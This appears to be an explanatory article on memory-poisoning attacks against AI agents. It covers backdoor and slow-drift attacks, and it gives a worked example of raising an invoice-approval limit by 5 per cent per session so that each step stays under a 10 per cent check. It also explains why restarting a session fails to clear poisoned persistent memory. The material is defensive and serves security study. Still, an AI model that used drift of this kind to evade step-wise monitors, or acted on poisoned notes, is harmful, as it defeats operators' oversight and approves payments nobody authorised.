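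The sequences covered four kinds of attack on agents with memory: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could look normal through most of a sequence and get past evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. A backdoor attack looks normal until its trigger condition occurs, while each step of a slow-drift attack can make a small change that is acceptable by itself.

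Suppose an agent may approve invoices of up to 1,000 dollars, and a check flags any note that raises the limit by more than 10 per cent. An attacker who gets a 5 per cent increase into each session never sets it off. After $n$ sessions the limit is

$$L_n = 1000 \times 1.05^n$$

which passes 10,000 dollars at the 48th session. Comparing each new limit with the original one would catch the drift at the second session, when the total increase is 10.25 per cent. But legitimate limits also rise over time, so somebody has to approve each new baseline.

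The study also found that an agent's behaviour could become more suspicious, then less so, before the attack took effect. A tester who saw the suspicious behaviour fade might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. The researchers recommend testing whole sequences, which takes more time and requires a record of what the agent remembered at each stage. The published account in Stuff doesn't give detection rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Simulated sequences also can't show how common such attacks are.

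### Starting again from a clean context

Starting a new thread removes everything that existed only in the old one. It is a good remedy for the accidental errors described earlier, especially if the user carries over the original requirements without the model's failed attempts. However, the user also loses any useful work in the old conversation.

Starting a new session doesn't remove poison from persistent memory. Every session in Yang and colleagues' benchmark began with a fresh context window, and the attacks still worked in later sessions. OpenClaw, the main target in the MemGhost study, loads its core memory files at the start of each session, so it reads any poisoned note in them again when it restarts.

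Restarting an agent therefore removes the poison only if its memory is clean too. An operator can switch memory off, delete the suspect entries or restore a copy of the store from before the attack. Torres and colleagues restored a copy between trials, resetting each agent to a saved snapshot of its working week. They knew exactly when the poison had arrived, but an operator may not know this if the poisoned note has lain dormant. An operator who restores too recent a copy keeps the poison, but going back a month loses a month of legitimate memories. Scanning the model's weights for hidden triggers wouldn't help to choose the date, because the poison is in the memory store.

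The source of the poison also has to be removed. If the hostile email is still in the inbox, a restored agent can read it again and save the same note.
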